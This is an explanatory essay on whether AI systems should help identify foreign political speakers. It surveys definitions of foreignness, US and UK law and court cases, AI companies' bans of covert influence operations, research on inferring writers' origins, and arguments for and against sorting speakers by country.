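# Should AI systems help tell foreign speakers from domestic ones?

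## What "foreign speaker" can mean, and where AI systems come in

Many governments treat political speech differently when it comes from abroad. Since 1938, US law has required people who do political or publicity work in the country for foreign interests to register and say whom they work for. Social media companies take down networks of accounts whose owners pose as locals. In the past few years, AI companies have begun to ban customers who use chatbots to write propaganda under false names, and to publish reports on who those customers seem to have been.

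All of these practices require someone to decide that a speaker is foreign, and "foreign" has more than one meaning. These differences affect what we should want from an AI system, because a tool that detects one kind of foreignness may be useless or dangerous when someone applies it to another.

### Four tests and six speakers

A speaker can be foreign by location, if they write from outside the country whose politics they address; by citizenship, if they are not a citizen of that country; or by state direction, if a foreign government instructs or pays them, whatever their location or citizenship.

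A speaker conceals when they hide any of these facts or lie about them. Concealment and foreignness can each occur without the other, but people tend to conflate them because the best-known cases, such as Russians posing as Americans, involved both.

Six imagined cases show what "foreign speaker" can mean. A Nigerian operator in Lagos runs an account in the voice of a Texan because posts about American politics earn advertising money. An American student posts about the US election from Berlin. A Russian citizen living legally in Ohio posts about the same election. An American commentator at home in the US secretly takes money from a foreign state. An Iranian journalist in exile writes about Iran under a pseudonym and hides their location. A foreign scholar working at a university in their own country criticises American policy under their own name. The country in question is Iran for the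 journalist and the United States for everyone else.

| Speaker | Outside the country? | Not a citizen? | Directed or paid by a foreign state? | Hides any of this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in Lagos | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| American student in Berlin | Yes | No | No | No |
| Russian citizen in Ohio | No | Yes | No | No |
| Secretly paid American commentator | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exiled Iranian journalist | Yes | No | No | Yes |
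| Foreign scholar | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Each column gives a different list. A rule based on location covers four of the six, including the student, but misses the commentator, the only one working for a foreign government. A rule based on citizenship also misses the commentator, and it covers the Russian in Ohio only for holding a Russian passport. The state-direction test identifies only the commentator. The concealment test identifies the commentator and the operator, but also the journalist, who has the best reasons of the six to hide.

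Many real accounts resemble the operator in Lagos. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S.* describes a pro-Trump account with an American flag in its name and more than 50,000 followers that appeared to be based in Nigeria. The Cipher Brief (2025) also found an anti-Trump account that gave its home as Charlotte, North Carolina, but connected through the Nigerian app store. Some accounts like these may belong to state actors (Ortutay, 2025, *Elon Musk might have just accidentally revealed that a lot of MAGA*), but many are probably after money. An outsider who knows only an account's country cannot tell whether it is run for a state or for profit.

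The paid commentator also has a parallel in a US indictment. In September 2024 prosecutors charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with secretly funding and directing a video company in Tennessee. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, RT sent the company about $9.7 million through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. That was nearly 90% of the company's bank deposits, and some wire notes described the payments as purchases of electronics. The company published nearly 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube alone, and never told its viewers about RT. These are allegations, and both defendants were at large.

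Fortune (2024) reported that prosecutors accused none of the commentators of wrongdoing and said some had received false information about where the money came from. So a foreign state can use a speaker who doesn't know it and sincerely denies it.

Hidden payment need not involve a foreigner. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, invented a consulting firm and offered 60 political influencers up to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video backing a congressional candidate, on the condition that they not tell viewers about the payment. Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026) quotes NewsGuard as saying that 21 expressed interest without objecting to the condition and five declined. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) puts the share who agreed at 35%. Each video would have deceived viewers about who was behind it, and none of the first three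 tests would have detected this.

The law does not settle which meaning is the right one, since American statutes use several. The registration law, U.S. Congress' *Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938* (1938), turns mostly on direction. It covers people who act at the order or request of a "foreign principal", or under its control, and its stated aim is to let the public judge what such people say "in light of their associations and activities". But a foreign principal need not be a state. The term also takes in foreign companies, and any person outside the United States unless it is established that they are a US citizen who is still domiciled there. Our student, if Berlin is a term abroad, falls outside the definition. An American who has settled in Berlin for good falls inside it. (Being a foreign principal carries no duty to register; that duty falls on whoever acts as an agent for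 one.)

Campaign finance law classifies the same people differently. It bars "foreign nationals" from giving or spending money in US elections, and the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Contributions and donations by foreign nationals*, excludes every US citizen from that term. The American settled in Berlin may therefore donate. The Russian in Ohio may donate with a green card (permanent residence) but not on a student visa, according to *Foreign nationals* (2017), guidance from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the ban. The FEC also quotes a federal court's finding that the ban "does not restrain foreign nationals from speaking out about issues", a ruling the Supreme Court affirmed in 2012.

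The journalist is the hardest of the six to place, because "concealment" can mean either withholding a fact or asserting a false one. The journalist withholds a name and a city but makes no false claim, since readers are correctly told that an Iranian is writing under a pseudonym. The operator in Lagos tells readers that they are hearing from a Texan. If concealment covers only pretence and hidden sponsorship, only the operator and the commentator are concealing anything. Much of the argument for judging concealment depends on whether anyone can apply that narrower definition reliably.

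### Where AI systems come in

There are four ways for an AI system, or the company that makes it, to take part in this sorting.

AI developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, can examine what their customers ask for and can ban users. They look for covert influence operations, which are organised efforts to sway opinion that hide who runs or pays for them. Because the companies can see users' requests, they sometimes catch a campaign while people are still writing it. They then make an attribution, a judgement about who is behind an account, a message or a campaign.

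OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) gives an example of attribution. The company banned a group of accounts that "very likely originated in Russia". The users wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. Because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, they used VPNs to connect through other countries. Their posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

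This attribution is mainly to a place. OpenAI names no Russian agency or funder, and it could not determine how a few real people in Israel, who may have represented the institute at conferences, were connected to the users in Russia. In terms of the six speakers, OpenAI established location and concealment with some confidence but did not determine whether a state directed the activity.

Developers also estimate a campaign's reach, usually on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. A Category One operation stays within a single community on a single platform. OpenAI put the Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Category Three, meaning it was active on several platforms and showed some signs of reaching a real audience.

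Bans of this kind are less tied to nationality than the headlines suggest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company removed from Claude. Four led back to governments or state media: two Russian, one Iranian and one from the United Arab Emirates. Two were run by companies in France and Turkey that sell influence to clients. Two appear to have been domestic, in Kenya and Bangladesh, and one had links to an Iranian opposition movement in exile. A rule against foreign states would have covered four of the nine. Anthropic could act against all of them because its *Usage Policy*, which does not mention nationality, forbids hidden sponsorship of political messages and fake personas that mislead people about their origin.

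Location still matters, though, because it can determine who gets access before anyone checks for deception. OpenAI blocks users in Russia, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran. A blogger in Tehran is therefore shut out of Anthropic's service even if they write honestly under their own name.

A platform can also infer the country an account is run from and show it on a profile or post as a country label, as X, formerly Twitter, began doing in November 2025. When the label contradicts what the profile claims, researchers call the account location-mismatched. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, explain that X uses aggregated IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, so the inference does not depend on what anyone writes. They also warn that some mismatched accounts belong to people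 who have moved. The label would expose our operator in Lagos, might embarrass the student if the profile still names a home town, and would show nothing unusual about the paid commentator.

Language models play a more direct part when someone uses one to guess a writer's origin from a text. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues did this for first languages in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities* (2026). They put a line before an English text saying it was written by a learner whose first language was, for example, Turkish, and measured the probability a language model gave the text. They repeated this for each candidate language and chose the one that made the text most probable. The larger of their two models was right for 96% of essays from an English exam and 84% of transcripts of spoken English.

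Those scores are high, but first language is not one of the three kinds of foreignness. The Russian in Ohio and a propagandist in Moscow have the same first language, and the American commentator, a native speaker, would not register as foreign at all. The texts also came from language learners who had no reason to disguise themselves, whereas the users OpenAI banned were asking a chatbot to disguise them.

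Researchers sometimes go further and infer state involvement. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-National Information Attacks*, studied 112 million comments on South Korean news articles. They started from 70 accounts that a South Korean institute had identified as foreign actors, trained a model on comments that people had labelled, and identified 23,998 suspected troll accounts. A comment counted as suspected trolling only if a region marker and non-native Korean suggested that the writer was in a particular neighbouring state, the comment condemned or praised on moral grounds, and its target fit that state's interests, as when it condemned South Korea. A private citizen of the neighbouring state who was angry at Seoul and acting independently could meet all three conditions. Kim and colleagues call their results suspected, not verified, because they infer state direction from location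 and opinion.

People with worse intentions can use the same ability. Anthropic also banned an account that was building a commercial surveillance platform aimed at users in Iran and the Gulf. Its operator gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leaning, with confidence ratings. The platform sorted people in the diaspora into supporters and opponents of the government. This is also origin detection, and it would find people like our exiled journalist. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models can match pseudonymous profiles to real people at scale, so pseudonyms offer less protection than they did. Anthropic's policy forbids unmasking people in order to harass, surveil or harm them, but it leaves room for content moderation and journalism, so whether a request is acceptable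 depends largely on who is asking and why.

Finally, engineers can build tools that attach proofs to files or to people, so that nobody has to guess. For files, these proofs concern provenance, the recorded origin and editing history of a file. Content Credentials are signed records of how a media file was made and changed, and they follow an open standard called C2PA. A watermark is a hidden statistical or visual signal that a given AI model produced the content. Neither shows where the file's author lives or who paid them.

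For people, identity verification means checking a person against a document, a biometric such as a face scan, or an official record. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, without revealing which one. All six of our speakers would qualify for one because they are real people. A passport check would reveal the nationalities of the operator and the Russian, and it would clear the commentator.

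People give three broad answers to whether AI systems should help with any of this. Some say yes, because citizens are entitled to know when a speaker in their politics is foreign, and AI can help them find out. Others say no, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and tools that sort people by country will mostly hurt those who have done nothing wrong. A third group wants AI systems to ignore nationality and help expose only speakers who deceive their audience about who they are or who is paying them.

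## The case for judging the speaker's origin rather than the message

People who want AI systems to help identify foreign speakers rely on three arguments, and each supports a different rule. The first is that a people's political decisions are its own, which would justify keeping outsiders away from them. The second is that listeners have an interest in knowing who is addressing them, which justifies only telling them who is speaking. The third is that a rule about origin, unlike a rule about content, doesn't require anyone to decide what is true. American and European law already contain versions of all three.

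### A people's decisions are its own

Jens David Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell, turned to the self-determination argument because he could not clearly support the more obvious one, that Russia had violated American sovereignty. Many Americans made that argument when Russian agents hacked and released Democratic Party emails in 2016. But under the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, a state that meddles in another's affairs breaks the rule against intervention only if it uses coercion. In *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, Ohlin (2017) called the operation corrosive but doubted that it was coercive. Coercion normally takes the form "do this, or suffer that", and nobody had threatened the voters, who read the leaked emails and the fake posts and then voted as they liked.

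He therefore treated the American people, and not the American state, as the victim. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A people has the right to decide its own political future, and in a democracy it does so through elections.
2. A foreign government that secretly works on an election is trying to put its own will in place of the people's.
3. So secret foreign interference violates the people's right, even if nobody makes a threat and officials count every vote correctly.

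A good result that outsiders have arranged is still not the people's own, even if the outsiders' messages are true and the foreign government's candidate would be better for the country. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a people has to win free institutions by its own efforts, and Michael Walzer took up the idea in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Both were writing about armies, but the argument also applies to foreign messages.

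The argument also permits a lot of foreign speech. Ohlin accepts that Vladimir Putin could have gone on Russian state television and urged Americans to vote for Donald Trump. In *A Roadmap for Fighting Election Interference*, Ohlin (2021) objects to foreign support for a candidate when it comes "systematically, surreptitiously, and covertly". On that version of the argument, a foreign scholar who criticises American policy under their own name does nothing wrong.

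Ohlin's remedies go further than his argument. In his 2020 book, *Election Interference*, he wants countries to prohibit outsiders from participating in elections. In the 2021 essay, he asks platforms to label political posts of foreign origin and, because people can disguise their location, suggests presuming that accounts are foreign until their owners prove otherwise. The scholar's posts would then be labeled, as would those of the American student in Berlin until the student proved their citizenship, but the commentator on a foreign state's payroll could avoid the label by showing a US passport.

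Ohlin answers several objections. Some lawyers think of self-determination as a right to found a state, which a people uses up once it has one. He replies that the right continues after the founding. Others ask how an election could fail to reflect the people's will when it is our only evidence of that will. Ohlin answers by asking how the election would have gone without the interference. The drawback of this reply is that interference then counts as a violation only if it had an effect.

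Ohlin's argument also invites a charge of hypocrisy, because the United States has interfered in other countries' elections. Ohlin replies that a past offender can still be a victim, and that supporting democratic self-government abroad differs from frustrating it. But each government would get to decide which of its own interventions were supportive. Keitner (2020), in *Foreign Election Interference and International Law*, finds states torn between wanting to constrain others and wanting to stay free themselves, which may be one reason they have not agreed on a rule. According to the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, Canada, Germany, Norway and Switzerland have all named the conduct of elections as an inherently governmental function, but only Switzerland mentioned disinformation campaigns. Ohlin is proposing a reading of international law that most states haven't adopted.

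American courts have adopted something close to this approach at home. The main case is *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission*, a challenge to the ban on foreign money in US elections, which Kavanaugh (2011) decided for a three-judge court. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to donate to three candidates and to print flyers supporting Barack Obama's re-election and hand them out in Central Park. Asenath Steiman, a medical resident with Canadian and Israeli citizenship, wanted to give money to Republicans. Neither was hiding anything or working for a government.

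The plaintiffs lost, and Kavanaugh based his reasoning on earlier Supreme Court decisions that had let governments bar foreign citizens from voting, serving on juries, and working as police officers, probation officers or public school teachers. He concluded that a political community may reserve the activities of self-government for its members, and he thought that spending money to elect a candidate was at least as close to self-government as teaching school. When the plaintiffs pointed out that minors and American corporations can't vote either but may still spend money on politics, Kavanaugh answered that the aim was to limit the influence of non-Americans, not of non-voters in general. In his view, the law could treat permanent residents differently because they have a long-term stake in the country and can serve in its armed forces.

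Kavanaugh read the ban as covering donations and any spending that expressly urges a vote for or against a candidate. He said that he was not deciding whether Congress could go further, for example by banning foreigners from speaking out on issues or from lobbying. The Supreme Court affirmed the result in 2012 without hearing full argument.

Critics attack the decision from opposite sides. *Contextualizing Corruption*, in the *Cardozo Law Review*, traces the cases behind it to a more xenophobic age and finds them hard to reconcile with *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), in which the Supreme Court condemned rules that favour some speakers over others. Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* argues that Kavanaugh read the ban so narrowly that a foreign government can secretly pay for political advertisements as long as they avoid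 phrases such as "vote for". An intelligence service with good legal advice could therefore avoid the ban that applied to Bluman's flyers.

A foreigner abroad has even less protection. Congress required groups that took American money for fighting HIV/AIDS overseas to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down that condition for American organisations in 2013, but in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) it allowed the condition for their foreign affiliates, by five votes to three. Kavanaugh, by then a justice, wrote that the affiliates were legally separate foreign organisations, and that such organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The dissenters thought the American groups were the real speakers, talking through their affiliates. The ruling concerns the speakers' own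 rights, not whether Americans have a right to hear them.

### Knowing who is speaking

Someone may doubt that outsiders should be kept out of anything and still want to know who they are. The argument for telling people has a simpler structure:

1. We judge what people tell us partly by who they are and what they stand to gain.
2. When a foreign government speaks through someone else, its audience can't make that judgement.
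3. So the audience is entitled to know, and whoever can find out should tell them.

In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on corporate spending in referendums, partly on the ground that voters can weigh an advocate's source and credibility for themselves. Voters can do this only if they know who the source is.

This is the reasoning behind the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Agents must register, and those who distribute political material for a foreign principal must also put a conspicuous notice on it. *Meese v. Keene* (1987) tested the notice requirement. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show three films from the National Film Board of Canada, two about acid rain and one about nuclear war. The Justice Department had classed them as "political propaganda", the Act's term at the time, and Keene feared that voters would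 hold it against him.

The Court ruled against him by five votes to three. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that Congress had required more information to help the public evaluate the films, without banning or censoring anything, and that the Act defined "propaganda" neutrally enough to cover accurate material. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that ordinary people don't consult statutory definitions and that such an official label leads them to distrust what they see. Congress moved closer to his view in 1995, when it replaced the phrase with "informational materials". Disclosing a speaker's origin can be defensible even when the wording of the label is not, which is a problem for anyone who designs one.

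Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which opened in July 2025 under the National Security Act 2023, is narrower in one respect. It covers people who act at the direction of a foreign government or its bodies, but not at the direction of private foreign companies. They must register political influence work within 28 days of agreeing to do it. If the state is on a special list, which began with Russia and Iran, they must register almost anything they do in the UK at its direction. The British equivalent of our paid commentator would have to register, but the equivalents of the other five speakers would not. Of all these rules, this scheme comes closest to the state-direction test, but it depends on people reporting themselves or on someone catching those who don't.

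The weak point of the listener argument is that it applies equally well to hidden domestic sponsors. Viewers of the TikTok videos that NewsGuard offered to pay for would have had the same complaint, although the imaginary sponsor was an American consulting firm. Defenders of a special rule for foreigners answer that a domestic sponsor at least has to live with the results. Justice Stevens made this point in a passage of his *Citizens United* partial dissent that Kavanaugh quotes, where he wrote that the framers of the Constitution feared foreign powers because those powers "had no basic investment in the well-being of the country". That is a fair reason to worry more about foreign sponsors, but it doesn't justify leaving domestic ones hidden.

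### A rule that need not decide what is true

The neutrality argument appeals most to the people who have to do the enforcing. Stated in full:

1. Anyone who polices political messages for truth or merit has to take sides in political disputes, and their mistakes will favour somebody.
2. Investigators can establish where a message came from without deciding whether it is true or whom it helps.
3. So it is safer to give a government or a company a rule about origin than a rule about content.

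Ohlin concedes that a federal agency policing political content would be dangerous, but thinks officials can define interference "in a politically neutral way, based solely on its foreign source". An AI company has similar reasons to like this approach, since it would rather not rule on whether a candidate is corrupt and often has evidence about where a customer is connecting from.

The Supreme Court gave this reasoning limited support in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025). A 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or have the app cut off from American app stores and hosting services. The government argued that China could collect sensitive data on 170 million American users and secretly manipulate what they saw. The justices unanimously upheld the law, treating it as content-neutral and basing their decision only on the data concern. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately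 that he was glad they had not relied on the manipulation argument, because what one person calls covert manipulation another may call editorial judgement. The Court therefore approved a rule based on who controls a platform, but did not hold that foreign control of speech is enough on its own to justify one.

The European Union went further in March 2022, within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Council of the EU banned the broadcast and online distribution of Sputnik and several RT channels because they were under the permanent control of the Russian leadership and had taken part in a propaganda campaign that threatened public order and security in the Union. RT France challenged the ban, but the EU's General Court upheld it that July. The judges reviewed RT France's broadcasts and found that they supported the invasion. The Council was judging content as well as origin,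 since a rule about origin alone would have covered every foreign state broadcaster in Europe.

Neutral rules can also have lopsided results. If a foreign state backs one party, removing the state's accounts takes support from that party only. The same rule would apply if the state changed sides, though, which is about as neutral as election law gets. A more serious worry is that someone has to decide which countries to investigate and how much evidence is enough, and those decisions can be biased even if the rule is neutral.

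### How much harm foreign campaigns do

The case so far rests on principle, but many of its supporters also believe that foreign campaigns change votes. The best-known attempt to check this concerns the Internet Research Agency, the company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media in 2016. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter account names. The polling firm YouGov questioned them in April 2016, again during the campaign, and after the election, when it asked how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts from every account these people followed, about 1.2 billion in all, and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as foreign operations.

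The Russian campaign reached many people, but most of them saw few of its posts. Extrapolating from their sample, Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed held about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans got roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the Russian campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Trump.

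The researchers compared each person's views before and after, and checked whether people with more exposure had moved further. They found no meaningful relationship on eight policy issues, on ideology or on how far apart people thought the candidates were. Because a small study can miss real effects, they also tested how large an effect they could rule out. For all but one of 18 outcomes, they could exclude anything above a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally a small effect. On voting, their model implied that exposure had reduced Trump's share by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a 1.15-point reduction to a 0.78-point increase.

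Eady and colleagues compare that range with Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, which they treat as his closest state, but Michigan was closer, at 0.23. The study makes a decisive effect look unlikely, especially given who saw the posts, but it can't exclude one in an election that Ohlin notes was decided by about 80,000 votes in three states.

The study has other limits, which the researchers acknowledge. Nobody assigned the posts at random, and the data show what was in people's feeds, not what they read. The study covers only Twitter and does not examine the hacked emails, which may well have mattered more. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been indirect, by convincing Americans that it had worked and so making them doubt their own elections.

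The 2026 US midterms brought new operations with better tools. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reports that in September, researchers who track pro-Russian bots found 16 videos with the CNN logo in which supposed celebrities called Democrats criminals and paedophiles and told people not to vote for them. Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* attributes videos from the same campaign, with high confidence, to a Russia-aligned operation called Overload and to a foundation set up by the late Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Graphika, which maps online networks, based this on the features of the posts and videos and on how they spread. It listed nine Democratic politicians among the targets and found clips with fake BBC and Politico branding that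 claimed Democrats were inventing Russian interference.

Bloomberg, as quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), describes the celebrity clips as AI fabrications, but Graphika found that some used genuine footage with false text laid over it.

The audience was largely fake too, made up of bots. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings: a clip could gain up to 200,000 views in its first hour and then stop gaining them, with almost no likes or reposts. Meduza also reports on a separate network, Storm-1516, which researchers have linked to Russian military intelligence. In October it spread baseless accusations of sexual assault against James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, and one post passed 1.3 million views. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats,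 said that a classified intelligence report blamed Moscow for the online campaign against candidates. The report is not public, but their account fits what outside researchers had found. They added that the agencies had no proof of any attempt to hack election systems.

Just before the vote, China-linked accounts on X also posed as American voters and questioned the integrity of the elections, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). Graphika found the accounts and tied them to Spamouflage, a long-running network. One had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog on Philippine culture, and Graphika couldn't tell whether it had been hijacked or bought. The Chinese embassy denied any interference. Darren Linvill, who studies such networks at Clemson University, saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political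 conversation". He thought Spamouflage was much better at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora into silence, a harm that counting changed votes would not detect.

Since nobody can run Eady's kind of study while a campaign is under way, investigators usually fall back on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo set out in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) and which OpenAI used to rate the Burke Institute campaign. The full scale runs as follows:

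| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

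The scale has a practical advantage here, because it counts communities and platforms and ignores raw views, so a botnet that watches its own videos doesn't move them up a category. But the scale measures spread, and Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as a way to avoid measuring changes in people's behaviour. An operation that persuades nobody could still reach Category Six if officials reacted strongly enough. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral and underrates those that work by building relationships, which AI makes cheaper. For example, a fake friend who talks to forty people for a year would barely register.

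Even if the effects are small, Ohlin argues, we should measure a threat by the disruption it could cause, not the damage it did. He could give a better answer, that some acts are wrong without doing any damage. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives the example of a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything as he found it. You have lost nothing, but he has still wronged you, because it was for you to decide who came in. Likewise, a person who votes illegally in a landslide has done wrong even though the result would have been the same. If the people's right is a right to run their own election, a foreign agency violates it by secretly joining in, whether or not anyone listens.

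I think this works, but it means Ohlin can no longer explain the violation by asking how the election would have gone without the interference, as he did in 2017. He is left with the secrecy and the intrusion, which fits his 2021 version better. The listener argument needs no change to handle small effects, because a reader who has been lied to about who is speaking has a complaint even if the lie didn't change their vote.

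The size of the effect still matters to the choice of remedy. Prosecutors can indict the managers of a troll farm that changed no votes, because the burden falls on the people who did wrong. Labelling every account run from abroad, or asking every citizen to prove their citizenship, burdens millions of other people, which is much harder to justify if most of the videos' viewers were bots.

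## The case against sorting speakers by country

Opponents of sorting think those burdens would be wrong even if foreign campaigns changed votes. They hold that readers are entitled to hear foreigners, that an argument's merit doesn't depend on where it comes from, and that outsiders have a stake in what powerful countries decide. They also point to how governments have used lists of foreign speakers.

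Supporters of disclosure usually reply that telling readers where a speaker comes from silences no one. A foreign scholar can still criticise American policy, and readers who know the scholar is abroad can still agree. This reply works much better against some of the arguments against sorting speakers by country than against others.

### The right to hear a foreigner

In 1963 the US Post Office held back a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, addressed to Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher. A 1962 statute required postal officials to detain unsealed foreign mail if the Treasury judged it "communist political propaganda". The Post Office then sent the addressee a reply card. If he didn't return it within 20 days, officials destroyed the item and assumed he wanted nothing similar in future. For a time they also kept a list of people who had asked for such mail.

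Lamont sued instead of returning the card. The Post Office answered that his lawsuit showed he wanted the propaganda, so it would deliver his mail from then on, and a lower court dismissed the case as moot. The Supreme Court heard it anyway, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), all eight justices who took part found the statute unconstitutional. Justice Douglas, writing for the Court, ruled on the narrow ground that nobody should have to ask the government in writing for their own mail. A schoolteacher without tenure, or anyone who needed a security clearance, might decide it was safer not to ask. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, this was the first case to recognise a "right to receive" under the First Amendment.

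The government argued that returning a card was only an inconvenience. Justice Brennan replied in a concurring opinion that the government may not inhibit the exercise of First Amendment rights any more than it may prohibit it, and that a marketplace of ideas with sellers and no buyers would be "barren." The government also complained that the countries sending the propaganda kept American publications out, but Brennan did not think this justified doing the same.

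The right in *Lamont* belongs to the American reader. Brennan expressly left open whether the First Amendment protects propaganda that a foreign government prepares abroad, and the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling on overseas affiliates suggests that the foreign sender has no such right. *Lamont* restrains only the government, so OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse customers in Russia or Iran without violating anyone's First Amendment rights. American readers would still lose whatever an honest blogger in Tehran would have written with those companies' help.

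The disclosure reply is strongest here. In *Meese v. Keene*, the 1987 case about the Canadian films, the Court said the problem in *Lamont* was that the government detained the mail, not that it called the mail propaganda. A country label doesn't hold up the material or require the reader to do anything, so *Lamont* is a good argument against blocking foreign speech but a weak one against labelling it. Its reasoning would count against a chatbot or a news feed that quietly ranked foreign writers lower, since readers would miss the material without even the notice card sent in *Lamont*.

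### When origin is evidence

Suppose our foreign scholar argues that an American tariff raises prices for American buyers, and cites import figures. A reader who answers "but you're not American" has not found a mistake in the figures. Logicians call this the genetic fallacy, which means treating the origin of a claim as if it settled whether the claim is true. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel described it in their 1934 logic textbook, and the idea explains much of the resistance to sorting speakers. If an argument is bad, someone can show what is wrong with it, and if nobody can, the author's nationality doesn't show that it is bad.

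But much political speech consists of testimony, which the reader has to take on trust. In that case the source is fair evidence, and probability theory shows how much. A reader who hears a speaker assert something should ask how likely the speaker would be to say it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and the reader's odds that the claim is true should rise by that factor:

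new odds = old odds × P(speaker says it, if true) ÷ P(speaker says it, if false)

A reader might start out thinking there is a 1% chance that an accusation of sexual assault against a candidate is true, like the baseless ones that the Russian network Storm-1516 spread about James Talarico. A careful local reporter might publish the accusation 60% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were false. That ratio of 30 should raise the reader's estimate to about 23%. A troll farm would publish the accusation either way, so its ratio is 1 and the reader's estimate should stay at 1%.

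The important question is whether the speaker would have said the same thing regardless of the truth, and country is a poor guide to that. A foreign scholar has a reputation to lose, while an American commentator paid from abroad may say whatever the funder wants. An operator in Lagos who writes "as a Texan, I've seen this myself" is a special case, because the statement is testimony and the reader is relying partly on the false claim about where the writer is from.

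Supporters of labels are right that it is often reasonable to discount an argument because of its source, even when each of its premises is correct. A propagandist can mislead people with true statements by leaving out the inconvenient ones, and readers can't check an omission. Checking an argument also takes hours, while noticing its source takes seconds, and readers are busy. They therefore have good reason to want to know a speaker's interests and who pays them. They have much less reason to want a tool that reports only the speaker's country, because people may treat a label such as "Nigeria" as evidence of dishonesty when it reveals little about whether the speaker is honest.

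### People whom a decision affects

The acid rain in the Canadian films from *Meese v. Keene* came partly from American smokestacks, so Canadians had an interest in American pollution law but no vote on it. Many democratic theorists think this is a problem under the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some say in making it.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin followed the principle a long way in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. His argument goes roughly like this:

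1. A democracy has to know who its voters are before it can hold a vote, so voting can't settle who belongs.
2. We usually let territory or nationality decide, and the best justification for doing so is that people who live together affect one another's interests.
3. If shared interests are the justification, then outsiders whose interests are also at stake have the same kind of claim.
4. Nobody can tell in advance whom a decision will affect, because that depends on which options people consider and which one they choose. So the claim extends to everyone whom any possible decision might affect.

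Goodin concluded that, in principle, almost everyone in the world should have a vote on almost everything. He knew this sounded extreme, and considered more modest substitutes, such as making countries compensate outsiders whom their decisions harm.

Robert Nozick gave a well-known counterexample to the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), four men propose to a woman. Her choice will affect all four deeply, but none of them has a right to vote on whom she marries. David Miller objected that democracy needs a fairly stable group whose members trust one another and live with their decisions together. Other critics would give a say only to people who have to obey the resulting laws. On any of these views, Americans may exclude foreigners from their elections, as the court in *Bluman* allowed them to do with campaign money.

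The objections are strong against giving foreigners a vote, but weaker against the modest claim that foreigners should get a hearing. Nozick's suitors can each propose even though they have no vote. The Canadian film-makers were asking for much the same thing, which Ohlin's proposal to prohibit outsiders from participating in elections would deny them.

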